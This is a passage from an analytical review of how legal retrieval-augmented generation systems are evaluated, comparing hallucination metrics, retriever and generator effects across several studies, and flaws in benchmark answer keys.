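The August paper's strict rate is meant to count only contradicted claims, but it can be higher than the broad rate, as the GPT-5 results on the civil code showed. This happens in 10 of the 28 combinations of system and question set across the two tests. For E5 with GPT-4 on the manually written GDPR questions, the strict rate is 18.3 percent and the broad rate is 4.2 percent.

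Das and colleagues don't explain this, but their May paper suggests a reason. The broad claim-level rates in August are the same as the May figures for RAGChecker's hallucination measure, which counts a claim only if neither the reference answer nor any passage supports it. For the strict rate, Das and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues, whose software compares each claim with one reference text. If the strict rate uses only the reference answer or only the passages, it can include a claim that the other supports.

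Suppose a user asks how long a company has to answer someone's request for their personal data. The correct answer, given in the reference, is one month. The retriever also returns the GDPR's rule on data breaches, which gives companies 72 hours to notify the authorities. If the system answers 72 hours, and the software reduces this to (company, must respond within, 72 hours), the checker may find that the passage supports the claim and the reference answer contradicts it. The claim would then count towards the strict rate but not the broad one.

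If both rates came from the same labels, the software's checking errors alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because a claim wrongly labelled as contradicted would count towards both rates. These errors do make the strict rate less trustworthy, since the software is poor at recognising contradictions in legal text.

If this explanation is right, neither rate includes all the errors. E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest broad rate of any system in either test, at 4.2 percent, or 3 of 71 answers. But the checker labelled a claim as contradicted in 13 of those 71 answers, so at least 10 answers had a contradicted claim but no error that the broad rate counts. Das and colleagues also treat the gap between the two rates as a sign of how many claims are unsupported but not contradicted. That works only if every answer counted in one rate is also counted in the other. Publishing each claim's relation to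 both texts would remove the uncertainty.

### What a list of claims leaves out

Faithfulness, hallucination and noise sensitivity all concern statements the answer makes, so none of them counts omissions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores them too. In RAGChecker, an omission lowers recall, and it also lowers context utilisation if the retrieved passages contained the missing claim. However, every missing claim counts equally. If an answer includes nine of the reference answer's ten claims but leaves out the exception that decides the case, its recall is still 90 percent, whereas Butler and Butler's entailment test would mark the whole answer as incorrect.

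Lawyers seem to look for omissions as a separate step. Enguehard and colleagues asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers typically broke it into assertions, checked whether each was true and relevant, and then looked for anything critical that was missing. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about payment terms correctly gives the 45-day deadline for paying invoices but leaves out that late payment can lead to the suspension of services. The judge model lists this omission, which is more useful to a reviewer than a slightly lower recall score.

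*Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) combines a claim list with a verdict on the whole answer. Its judge model first lists the claims necessary to answer the question, then marks the answer incorrect if it gets something wrong, partial if it leaves out a necessary claim, and complete if it includes them all. This seems better than an average over claims for deciding whether someone can rely on an answer. An answer that left out the 60-day exception couldn't be complete, however many accurate details it included. But this only works if the judge lists the exception as necessary. If it doesn't, an answer without the exception can still be marked complete.

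Splitting an answer can also remove the conditions that make a statement true. Hu and colleagues give the example of (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. Legal rules often depend on such conditions. "You have 30 days to appeal" is wrong for someone who has lost a case against a federal agency. If the software reduces it to (appeal, time limit, 30 days), the checker may match it with the reference answer's statement about the ordinary limit and mark it correct. Longer claims would keep more conditions but be more likely to mix true and false material.

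Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the links between them. Suppose an answer says that the limit is 60 days because the appeal concerns veterans' benefits. The limit is right, and the appeal may well concern benefits, but the reason is wrong, because the longer limit applies when a federal agency is a party. If the answer is split into two triplets, both could pass. A reader who relied on the stated reason would get the deadline wrong in a benefits case with no federal party. Hu and colleagues concede that triplets are poorly suited to errors of reasoning, because each one covers only a small part of the text.

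*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Factual correctness averaged 72 percent, but the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40 percent, so a grader who checked only the facts would have missed the main weakness. All three models failed the written judgment, and the highest score was GPT-4.1's 37 out of 100. The examining committee worried that the fluent writing could mislead inexperienced lawyers. These models are now old, and newer ones may well reason better.

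Grading by legal issue keeps more of the answer's structure. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) arranges the issues in a court judgment as a tree, with the final order at the root. The grader checks whether the model reached the judge's conclusion on each issue. If the court allowed only part of a claim for money, the model must also correctly state the exact amount, the date from which interest runs and the method of payment. The grader can then see whether a wrong final order followed from a mistake on an earlier issue. However, someone has to build a tree for each case, and a model can still reach the judge's conclusion on an issue for a bad reason.

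## Does retrieval or reasoning cause more of the errors?

Published studies conflict on which component developers should improve first. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval sets the upper limit on performance for many legal RAG systems. Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to eliminate hallucination. Kim and Lee report that answers can get worse as the retriever finds more of the relevant law.

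Studies disagree in large part because they compared different components and counted different things as errors. When one or a few documents can settle the question, the retriever seems to have more influence than the generator on whether the answer is right. The generator has at least as much influence as the retriever on whether the answer stays within the retrieved text.

### Three retrievers and two generators

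Butler and Butler left the rest of the system at its default settings for all six combinations of retriever and generator, so only the models changed.

| Retriever | Generator | Correct | Grounded | Labelled passage retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 96% | 52% |
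| Text Embedding 3 Large | GPT-5.2 | 76% | 87% | 52% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | GPT-5.2 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

Average correctness was 94.0 percent with Kanon 2 Embedder as the retriever, 76.5 percent with Text Embedding 3 Large and 74.0 percent with Gemini Embedding 001. It was 82.3 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator and 80.7 percent with GPT-5.2. The best and worst retrievers differed by 20 percentage points, while the generators differed by less than 2.

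To check whether chance could explain these gaps, they fitted a regression:

yₑₗᵢ = αᵢ + βₑ + γₗ + δₑₗ + εₑₗᵢ

Here y is 1 if the answer to question i from retriever e and generator l passes the test, and 0 if it fails. The term α is the difficulty of the question, so the regression compares answers to the same question. β is the effect of the retriever, γ is the effect of the generator, and δ is their interaction, meaning any extra gain or loss from a particular pairing. ε is whatever remains. The calculation also allows for the six answers to one question tending to succeed or fail together.

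They ran the regression for correctness, for groundedness and for both at once. The decision tree would label an answer that passes both as having no error. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the effect didn't exist.

| Effect | Correct | Grounded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | below 0.001 | 0.011 | below 0.001 |
| Generator | 0.499 | 0.021 | 0.119 |
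| Interaction | 0.962 | 0.017 | 0.479 |

The choice of generator had no detectable effect on correctness, and its effect on groundedness depended on the retriever. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.2 lowered groundedness by 9 points with Text Embedding 3 Large and by 10 with Gemini Embedding 001. With Kanon 2 Embedder, it raised groundedness by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 is much more likely to hallucinate when the retrieved passages are irrelevant, and they warn against ranking generators by a single groundedness score.

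The generators could still differ in quality despite the p-value of 0.499. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6.5 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro's favour to about 3 points in GPT-5.2's. A 6-point difference would matter to a law firm, but it would still be much smaller than the gap between the best and worst retrievers.

### Is retrieval a ceiling?

All six combinations answered more questions correctly than their retriever found labelled passages for, so a system can answer correctly without retrieving the labelled passage. Kanon 2 Embedder found the labelled passage for 34 more questions than Text Embedding 3 Large did. Average correctness was 17.5 points higher with Kanon 2 Embedder, or about one more correct answer for every two additional passages found.

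The conclusion holds in a looser sense. Both generators got more than 90 questions right with Kanon 2 Embedder, but no more than 77 with either of the two weaker retrievers. A developer with a weak retriever would have gained little on these questions by switching between the two generators.

Butler and Butler also claim that retrieval failures cause most hallucinations in legal RAG systems. Their results support this for only one of the two generators, GPT-5.2, which gave far fewer ungrounded answers with Kanon 2 Embedder than with the other two retrievers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 5 ungrounded answers with Kanon 2 Embedder, 8 with Gemini Embedding 001 and 4 with Text Embedding 3 Large, even though Text Embedding 3 Large missed 34 more labelled passages than Kanon 2 Embedder.

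If both weaker retrievers had matched Kanon 2 Embedder's results, GPT-5.2 would have given 9 ungrounded answers in total instead of 34, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have given 15 instead of 17. Newer generators may well handle irrelevant passages better, which testers can check by adding a model to a list in Butler and Butler's code.

### One strong retriever

The large retriever effect comes almost entirely from Kanon 2 Embedder. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst components, with and without Kanon 2 Embedder.

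| Measure | Components compared | All three retrievers | Without Kanon 2 Embedder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Retrievers | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Correctness | Generators | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Groundedness | Retrievers | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Groundedness | Generators | 5.7 | 9.5 |

A tester who had only the Google and OpenAI retrievers would probably have concluded that neither the retriever nor the generator affected correctness much, and that hallucination depended mainly on the generator.

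Isaacus, the company that Butler and Butler founded, sells Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released the code, data and results. But they chose the law book, the questions and the competing models, so a test on someone else's data would be more useful than another run on theirs.

In a study published in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested 46 combinations of search method, embedding model and passage length on Canadian case law. Kanon 2 did slightly worse than the other embedding models. The first ten documents retrieved by its best configuration included 40.6 percent of the cases that legal annotators had chosen, compared with 45.6 percent for the best configuration of Gemini Embedding 2.

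This comparison doesn't directly repeat Butler and Butler's, because it tested a newer Google model and the two best configurations used different search methods. Still, it suggests that Kanon 2's 34-point lead on one Victorian law book won't carry over to every legal collection.

### A wider range of generators

Butler and Butler's two generators were both leading models of their time, which limits how much they could differ in strength. Das and colleagues compared four generators of very different strength, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, with two retrievers. With BM25 as the retriever and GPT-5 as the generator, 8.3 percent of answers on Luxembourg's civil code contained at least one unsupported claim. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama raised that to 45.8 percent, while replacing BM25 with E5 raised it to 22.0 percent.

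The order was reversed on the GDPR, where the same system started at 20.1 percent and the rate rose to 29.5 percent with Llama and 36.2 percent with E5. Which component mattered more therefore depended on the body of law, even with the same models.

Averages over all eight systems depend less on the starting point. These are the gaps, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest average shares of affected answers.

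| Components compared | Civil code | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| All four generators | 26 | 18 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 only | 3 | 3 |
| The two retrievers | 8 | 6 |

Across all four generators, the choice of generator matters more than the choice of retriever, but between the two GPT models the gap nearly disappears, much as it did for correctness in Butler and Butler's test. A firm choosing between two leading models can learn more from the two-model comparison, while the four-model comparison is more relevant to a firm that wants to run a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep client files private.

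Averages also hide how a retriever's effect depends on the generator. On the GDPR, replacing BM25 with E5 lowered GPT-4's rate from 30.9 to 20.1 percent but raised GPT-5's from 20.1 to 36.2 percent. Butler and Butler found no such interaction for correctness and advise that developers can choose the best retriever and generator separately. That advice looks risky for developers mainly concerned about unsupported claims.

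The two studies also measured different things. Das and colleagues count claims that neither the passages nor the reference answer supports. If the retriever returns a rule that doesn't apply and the generator reports it accurately, they don't count an error. Their rate therefore leaves out most retrieval errors, as defined in the decision tree, and is closer to a measure of groundedness than of correctness. Butler and Butler's regression also found that the generator had a significant effect on groundedness, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

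### Questions that don't sound like the law

Butler and Butler's questions share few words with the passages that answer them. This tests whether a retriever can match meaning, but it also makes retrieval harder and probably widens the performance gap between retrievers. A criminal lawyer who knows the terms used in the Charge Book would ask questions that share more words with the relevant passages, making them easier for a weak retriever to find.

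The two tests by Das and colleagues suggest how much a question's wording can matter to retrieval. In the first test, which used questions written by GPT-4, BM25's keyword search led to fewer affected answers than E5 in four of eight comparisons. In the second, which used a legal expert's questions, E5 did better in all six. GPT-4 may have reused words from the legal text, which would help a keyword search. But the two sets of questions could differ in other ways, and the answers to the expert's questions were generally shorter.

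Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions based on real decisions, without naming the decisions, in the styles of laypeople and legal professionals. BM25 found 19.3 percent of the annotators' cases in its first ten documents, less than half the figure for the best embedding model. In the basic configurations, retrieval was always better for questions in the professional style.

One of their search methods narrowed that gap. It has a generator draft an answer, searches again using the draft, and repeats. Zhao and colleagues think it works because the drafts use legal terminology. If so, part of the apparent retrieval problem is a problem of legal understanding, which a better generator might fix.

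Poor retrieval in commercial tools can have the same cause. Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, which the tool would have had to identify before it searched. A grader would record a retrieval failure, but a larger database or better ranking might not have prevented it.

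### When better retrieval went with worse answers

For each citizen's question to the finance ministry, Kim and Lee's system retrieved 200 of 41,389 passages of Korean law, reranked them and gave the top 20 to the generator. Kim and Lee tested twelve configurations, which combined three search methods (embedding, keyword and a hybrid), two versions of a reranker (one fine-tuned on Korean legal questions) and two generators, GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5. An answer counted as correct if its conclusion and reasoning both matched the ministry's reply.

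For each configuration they fitted a logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × Recall@200 + β₂ × NDCG@20

P is the probability that the answer is correct. Recall@200 is the share of the laws cited in the ministry's reply that appear in the retriever's 200 passages. NDCG@20 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the reranker placed those laws in the top 20. A positive coefficient means correct answers become more likely as the score rises. The p-values are in brackets.

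| Generator | Search method | Reranker | Ranking (NDCG@20) | Coverage (Recall@200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Embedding | Fine-tuned | 1.64 (0.018) | −1.30 (0.038) |
| GPT-4o | Embedding | Standard | 0.83 (0.161) | 0.15 (0.732) |
| GPT-4o | Hybrid | Fine-tuned | 1.41 (0.026) | −0.59 (0.239) |
| GPT-4o | Hybrid | Standard | 1.01 (0.121) | −0.20 (0.667) |
| GPT-4o | Keyword | Fine-tuned | 1.10 (0.084) | 0.17 (0.747) |
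| GPT-4o | Keyword | Standard | 0.78 (0.110) | 0.49 (0.139) |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Embedding | Fine-tuned | 0.89 (0.150) | −0.08 (0.881) |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Embedding | Standard | 1.66 (0.014) | −0.73 (0.180) |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Hybrid | Fine-tuned | −0.92 (0.169) | 0.59 (0.186) |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Hybrid | Standard | 0.85 (0.201) | −0.03 (0.942) |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Keyword | Fine-tuned | 0.53 (0.467) | 0.00 (0.994) |
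| EXAONE-3.5 | Keyword | Standard | 0.95 (0.169) | −1.09 (0.027) |

The evidence that good ranking helps is fairly consistent, with a positive coefficient in eleven of the twelve configurations. The evidence that coverage hurts is weak, since seven of its coefficients are negative, four are positive and one is practically zero, and only two are significant. Kim and Lee ran the same regressions for matching conclusions and for clearly incorrect answers. Across all three outcomes, 18 of the 36 ranking coefficients and 4 of the 36 coverage coefficients were significant, when chance alone would produce about two in each group.

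They interpret the negative coefficients as information overload, in which too many documents overwhelm the generator. That can't be the direct explanation, because the generator received 20 passages whether coverage was high or low. The regression also holds the ranking score constant. If two questions have the same ranking score and one has higher coverage, the extra relevant laws retrieved for that question probably ranked 21st to 200th, so the generator never saw them.

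Comparing different questions can also mislead, because a question that is easy to search for may be hard to answer. High coverage will then go with wrong answers without causing them. Butler and Butler avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Kim and Lee do not avoid it in their regressions, and they describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. With Qwen models, ranking quality was higher for the professional-style questions than for the lay ones (0.508 against 0.442), but the answers were slightly less accurate (41.4 percent against 43.5). The professional-style questions may have been harder to answer.

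Even the ranking effect is smaller than it first appears. Kim and Lee report that in the first configuration, a one-unit increase in NDCG@20 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more than five, but one unit is the entire scale, from the worst possible ranking to a perfect one. The actual averages were between 0.14 and 0.23. With the same coefficient, an increase of 0.1 would raise correctness from about 14 percent to about 16 percent.

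None of the configuration changes made much difference. GPT-4o's correctness was 12.5 to 13.8 percent with retrieval and 10.4 percent without, and EXAONE-3.5's was 11.3 to 14.4 percent with retrieval and 9.5 percent without. All three search methods were poor. For more than half the questions, they found none of the laws the ministry had cited, even among 200 passages, and coverage differed by less than 3 points between the best and worst methods. Since the experiment didn't include a good retriever, it couldn't show what effect one would have.

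### Counting causes instead of swapping parts

Magesh and colleagues couldn't swap out parts of the commercial tools, but they counted how often each of their four causes contributed to a hallucination. The table gives each cause's share of a tool's hallucinated answers in spring 2024. One answer can count under several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
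|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool differed mainly in reasoning. Over the 202 questions, reasoning errors contributed to roughly 10 hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 41 from Westlaw's tool, whose longer answers gave it more opportunities to make them. Poor retrieval contributed to roughly 16 and 13. It accounts for a larger share of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers largely because Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many hallucinated answers overall.

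The table also leaves out retrieval failures that ended in a refusal. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions. Magesh and colleagues attribute this to its smaller collection, which contains only articles by in-house lawyers. Counting those answers would probably make retrieval look like a much bigger problem for that tool.

Kim and Lee adapted these causes and had GPT-4o assign them. It classified 71 to 73 percent of GPT-4o's errors as misinterpretation of the law and 26 to 28 percent as incorrect retrieval. These labels are much weaker evidence than the ones lawyers assigned. The judge model was given the question, the ministry's reply and the system's answer, but not the retrieved passages. Its instructions defined incorrect retrieval as relying on "wrong, irrelevant, or non-existent laws". An invented statute would therefore count as a retrieval failure,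 even if the retriever had found the right statute.

The results for EXAONE-3.5 suggest that the judge's error labels don't reflect how much of the relevant law the generator received. With hybrid search and the standard reranker, the judge blamed retrieval for 38 percent of errors. With the fine-tuned reranker, it blamed retrieval for 60 percent. Yet the share of cited laws that reached the top 20 was almost identical, at 28.8 percent with the standard reranker and 29.0 percent with the fine-tuned one.

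### Giving the generator the right cases

Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test of how much retrieval matters. They had three generators answer from passages retrieved from the whole collection, and again from passages taken only from the cases the annotators chose. Accuracy is the share of an answer's claims that the reference answer supports, and groundedness is the share that the passages support.

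| Generator | Accuracy, retrieved cases | Accuracy, annotators' cases | Groundedness, retrieved cases | Groundedness, annotators' cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3% | 58.1% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.1% | 62.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 42.0% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 74.9% |

Supplying the annotators' cases raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points. With those cases, the best and worst of the three generators differed by only 5 points. These results, from different law and different models, support Butler and Butler's view that retrieval matters more for correctness. The true benefit of supplying the cases is probably smaller than measured, because the annotators based their reference answers on the same cases. An answer based on other suitable cases could be just as good but match the reference answer less closely.

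Even with the annotators' cases, groundedness rose by only 2 to 5 points, and the passages didn't support 20 to 25 percent of the claims. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 of Gemma's unsupported claims from this condition and classed about 58 percent as hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and confusion between general law and law specific to one case. The rest were valid background or concluding statements. Better retrieval would not have prevented most of the hallucinations in that sample, because the generator already had the right cases.

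A better retriever may fix even fewer of the errors in tasks that require more legal analysis. Zubaer and colleagues point out that, in studies that test retrieval and answering together, better access to the relevant law doesn't always lead to better answers. A developer whose users look up single rules of criminal procedure should probably improve the retriever first, but if users want full legal opinions, a generator that applies the law better may help more.

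## What if the answer key is wrong or incomplete?

Error counts help in choosing what to repair only if the answer key is right. In Butler and Butler's benchmark, a faulty reference answer distorts the mark for correctness, and a faulty labelled passage distorts the mark for retrieval. Groundedness depends on neither, so as long as the judge model keeps the comparisons separate, a faulty key can't make the decision tree record a hallucination that didn't happen. It can still make the tree record false retrieval and reasoning errors or miss real ones.

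| Fault in the key | What the system did | Label | Label with a sound key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference answer is wrong | Gave the right answer, using the labelled passage | Reasoning error | None |
| The reference answer is wrong | Gave the right answer, using another passage | Retrieval error | None |
| The reference answer is wrong | Gave the same wrong answer, following a misleading passage | None | Retrieval or reasoning error |
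| A second passage settles the question but has no label | Found only the second passage, and gave a grounded but wrong answer | Retrieval error | Reasoning error |
| The labelled passage doesn't settle the question | Found it and reported it accurately | Reasoning error | Retrieval error |

Under Magesh and colleagues' scheme, which counts every incorrect answer as hallucinated, a wrong reference answer would produce a false hallucination instead.

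Faults in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If 2 of the 100 reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to 2 of the 23 answers marked wrong for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Text Embedding 3 Large, and up to 2 of the 5 marked wrong for the same model with Kanon 2 Embedder. Image recognition has the same problem. On one benchmark in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 31 to 37 percent of the apparent errors of the five most accurate models were on images that the judges considered mislabelled.

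### Right answers without the labelled passage

With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least 25 correct answers without the labelled passage, and at least 21 of them were grounded.

Either other passages contained enough to answer these questions, which seems likely for many of them, or the judge was lenient about what counted as support. The averages don't show which happened, but a criminal lawyer could find out by reading the five passages behind each answer.

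If other passages did suffice, "retrieval accuracy" is a misleading name for the 52 percent, which measures how often the retriever found one chosen passage. At least 73 percent of searches would have found enough text, because at least that share of answers were both correct and grounded. For Kanon 2 Embedder, that minimum is 90 percent, compared with a published 86. These minimums don't determine the gap between the two retrievers, but it could easily be closer to 17 points than to the published 34.

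The effect on the error labels depends on the generator's accuracy. A wrong answer is falsely labelled a retrieval error when it is grounded and the generator had enough text to answer correctly but lacked the labelled passage. If Gemini answers correctly 95 percent of the time when it has enough text, 21 successes imply only about one failure. A generator that succeeds 65 percent of the time would have about 11 failures for the same 21 successes, and the tree would classify any grounded ones as retrieval errors. Incomplete labels may have distorted Gemini's error split only slightly, but they could badly distort a weaker model's.

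### Why better retrievers make the problem worse

In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) measured how often a search that returned no labelled document had still found the answer. They ran four retrievers on 858 questions from conversations about eleven subjects, including law, and used judge models to assess the top five documents for each question. They were studying whether systems refuse to answer at the right times, but the decision tree relies on the same kind of label.

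In one example, a user asked why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The retriever returned a document explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only with glucose. The benchmark counted that document as irrelevant, although the document labelled relevant contained the same passage word for word.

Of the searches that missed every labelled document, the share that had still found enough to answer the question was 28 percent for the weakest retriever and 72 percent for the strongest. A better retriever has fewer real failures, so a larger share of its apparent failures are false. A second judge model was stricter, but its results showed the same trend. On another benchmark, where human annotators had chosen the relevant passages, the share rose from 23 percent to about 40 percent.

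The judges could have rated documents sufficient just for being on the right topic, so Kochergin and Konovalov also tested whether a small generator could answer the questions from them. It answered 62 to 67 percent correctly when the judge had rated the unlabelled documents sufficient, 23 to 30 percent when the judge had rated them insufficient, and 1 percent with no documents. This is good evidence that the answers were in the text, although the exact percentages depend on the judge.

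The "retrieval error" label therefore becomes less reliable after a developer upgrades the retriever. In some of the answers that still get this label, the generator will have had enough text but reasoned badly from it.

### Laws that government attorneys missed

Experts can also get the reference answers wrong. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months at a time compiling tables that compare the states' unemployment insurance laws. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition of these tables into a benchmark called LaborBench. Some tables list only the states that have a particular rule. To make yes-or-no questions for every state, Hariri and Ho treated unlisted states as not having the rule, so any state the lawyers had overlooked got an incorrect "no" in the answer key.

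In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA, a statutory research tool developed at Stanford, on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. STARA answered "yes" 181 times when the answer key had "no". The researchers checked each case against the state's code and found that STARA was right in 135 of them. It made reasoning errors in another 44 and cited the wrong state's law in the other two.

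| STARA's score | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 92% |
| Precision (share of "yes" answers that were right) | 76% | 94% |
| Recall (share of true "yes" cases found) | 87% | 89% |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 81% | 91% |

Many of the omissions concerned when a state can let someone keep benefits paid by mistake. For California, the Department's tables listed only financial hardship as a ground for waiving repayment, but the statute also allows a waiver when the recipient wasn't at fault and recovery would be unfair. Afane and colleagues suggest that lawyers miss such provisions because states word them differently or put them in definitions and cross-references.

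LaborBench has no labelled passages, so nobody could apply the decision tree to it unchanged. But a grader who trusted the key would have seen 179 cases in which STARA found a provision from the right state and apparently misread it. The real number was 44, and some of those are doubtful. For example, Indiana's code still contains a method of calculating benefits that applies only to claims filed before July 2012. STARA said that Indiana "historically used" it, and the question didn't specify whether expired rules counted.

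The key also covered more law than STARA searched. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, regulations or policy documents allow some people to look only for part-time work while receiving benefits, but STARA searched only statutes. Those rules weren't in its collection, so no retriever could have found them there, although missing one looks like a retrieval failure.

STARA's corrected score of 92 percent isn't comparable with the 64 percent for Lexis+ AI and 58 percent for Westlaw's survey tool, because Afane and colleagues fully rechecked only STARA's disagreements with the key. In a sample of three question types, 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 apparent false positives and 5 of Westlaw's 47 were also correct. Correcting the key might not raise the two tools' scores, though, because any "no" they gave to the 135 questions would change from right to wrong.

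The review was also one-sided. The research team included people who had helped develop STARA. The team didn't systematically recheck answers where STARA and the key both said "no", so the corrected key may still have some omissions.

### A property question without enough facts

Butler and Butler found a different fault in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions on many subjects. In one question, two brothers, Tommy and James, split a plot of land in 2016. The recorded deeds gave Tommy Lot A and James Lot B. After Tommy died, his estate corrected his deed to Lot B, but James never corrected his to Lot A. The task is to identify who owns each lot, and the answer key lists Tommy as the owner of both.

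Butler and Butler object that property rules differ between jurisdictions and the question doesn't name one. They also think the key is almost certainly wrong, because the correction replaced Lot A with Lot B on Tommy's deed and so couldn't have left him with both. The first objection is stronger. If the answer depends on an unnamed jurisdiction's law, nobody can be sure that the key is wrong either. The best response would be to ask where the land is, but a grader using the key would mark that as an error.

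They report that most of the exam's legal questions were inappropriate, poorly framed or mislabelled, but don't give a count. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam with experts and AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Where they had changed a question's wording or answer, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. Clearer wording may account for some of that gain by making the questions easier.

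Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computer science, where experts can settle the right answer more reliably. Most of the humanities and social science answers that failed the first check remained uncertain. A legal benchmark can't avoid this uncertainty by limiting repairs to other fields.

### Keys that go out of date

A correct answer key can become wrong when the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked their own earlier benchmark, NitiBench, which used the text of Thai statutes as of 2024. Two years later, 2.3 percent of the citations in its main set were out of date, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. The share is small so far but will probably grow, because legislators had amended a quarter of the cited sections at some point.

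They also examined 53 legal benchmarks. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their answers, but only 9 record which version of the statute applies, and none grades a model on using the right version. Legal RAG Bench records neither a version nor a date for its questions, though Butler and Butler's reference list shows that they consulted the Criminal Charge Book on 27 November 2025.

If Victoria amended one of the offences in the book, a system that searched the original passages and followed them would still match the key. A newer generator might state the amended rule from its training, without support from the passages, and the tree would label that a hallucination. If a commercial tool with an up-to-date database found the new text and reported it accurately, the tree would record a retrieval error, because the answer conflicts with the key and the search didn't return the old passage.

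### Questions on which competent lawyers differ

Some answer keys accept only one of several defensible answers. *Validate Your Authority* gives the example of a model that labels a later court's treatment of a precedent "criticized" when the label in the key is "disagreed with". The benchmark counts this as an error, although the model correctly identified the treatment as negative.

The rules for grading can be open to interpretation too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 answers from Thailand's bar exam. Where the official rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the models came close to the majority reading. If a benchmark's developers choose its judge model by agreement with the examiners, they will therefore adopt the majority reading, even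 if the minority reading is just as sound.

### Comparing the remedies

It would help with such disagreements to have an expert write a reference answer for each defensible conclusion and pass any system whose answer entails one of them. But the expert has to think of the alternatives in advance, and an answer that presents one side of an unresolved dispute as settled law would still pass. For questions like the one about Tommy's land, adding the missing facts is a better solution.

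Incomplete passage labels need a different remedy, pooling, in which testers collect the top results from several retrievers and judge every passage in the combined set. This takes much less work than judging the whole collection, but it can miss many relevant passages. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of medical benchmarks, found that its first pool contained only about half of the relevant passages eventually identified. It then pooled the top 20 from each of six retrievers. For *NormasTCU* (2026), a collection of Brazilian legal norms, four experts judged 20 documents per query and could add others they knew of. They added few, which suggests that the pool had contained most of the relevant documents.

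Pooling would be practical for Legal RAG Bench, because three retrievers returning five passages for each of 100 questions produce at most 1,500 pairs to judge. But a new retriever may find good passages outside the pool, and the key would count them as misses. Kochergin and Konovalov instead recommend judging whether each set of retrieved passages contains the answer. In the decision tree, that judgement could replace the mark for the labelled passage. It would also cover cases where two passages answer the question only when combined. Testers would have to repeat it for every new retriever, which probably means using a judge model and checking a sample by hand.

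Dated answer keys deal with changes in the law. For each cited section, Akarajaradwong and colleagues now store both the current text and the text in force on the date of the court's decision. This requires a collection of old statutes, which many jurisdictions don't offer in a convenient form. The team had previously used only recent tax rulings that matched the current code, which kept the answers accurate but left just 50 questions.

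The key also needs the date of the events in the question, because the newest law isn't always the one that applies. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on 312 German questions about amended statutes. Web search tended to favour newer provisions even when an older version applied. Systems that identified the date of the events and then filtered the statutes by version did much better than models without retrieval.

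Expert review of disputed answers can catch any of these faults, and it often finds errors nobody was looking for. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) examined false alarms from AI agents that check legal citations, found 17 small mistakes in the original briefs, such as a wrong volume number, and corrected the key. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) used a model to flag suspect answers in LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, and propose corrections, which legal professionals reviewed line by line. Using a model to flag answers saves time, but errors it doesn't notice can stay in the key.

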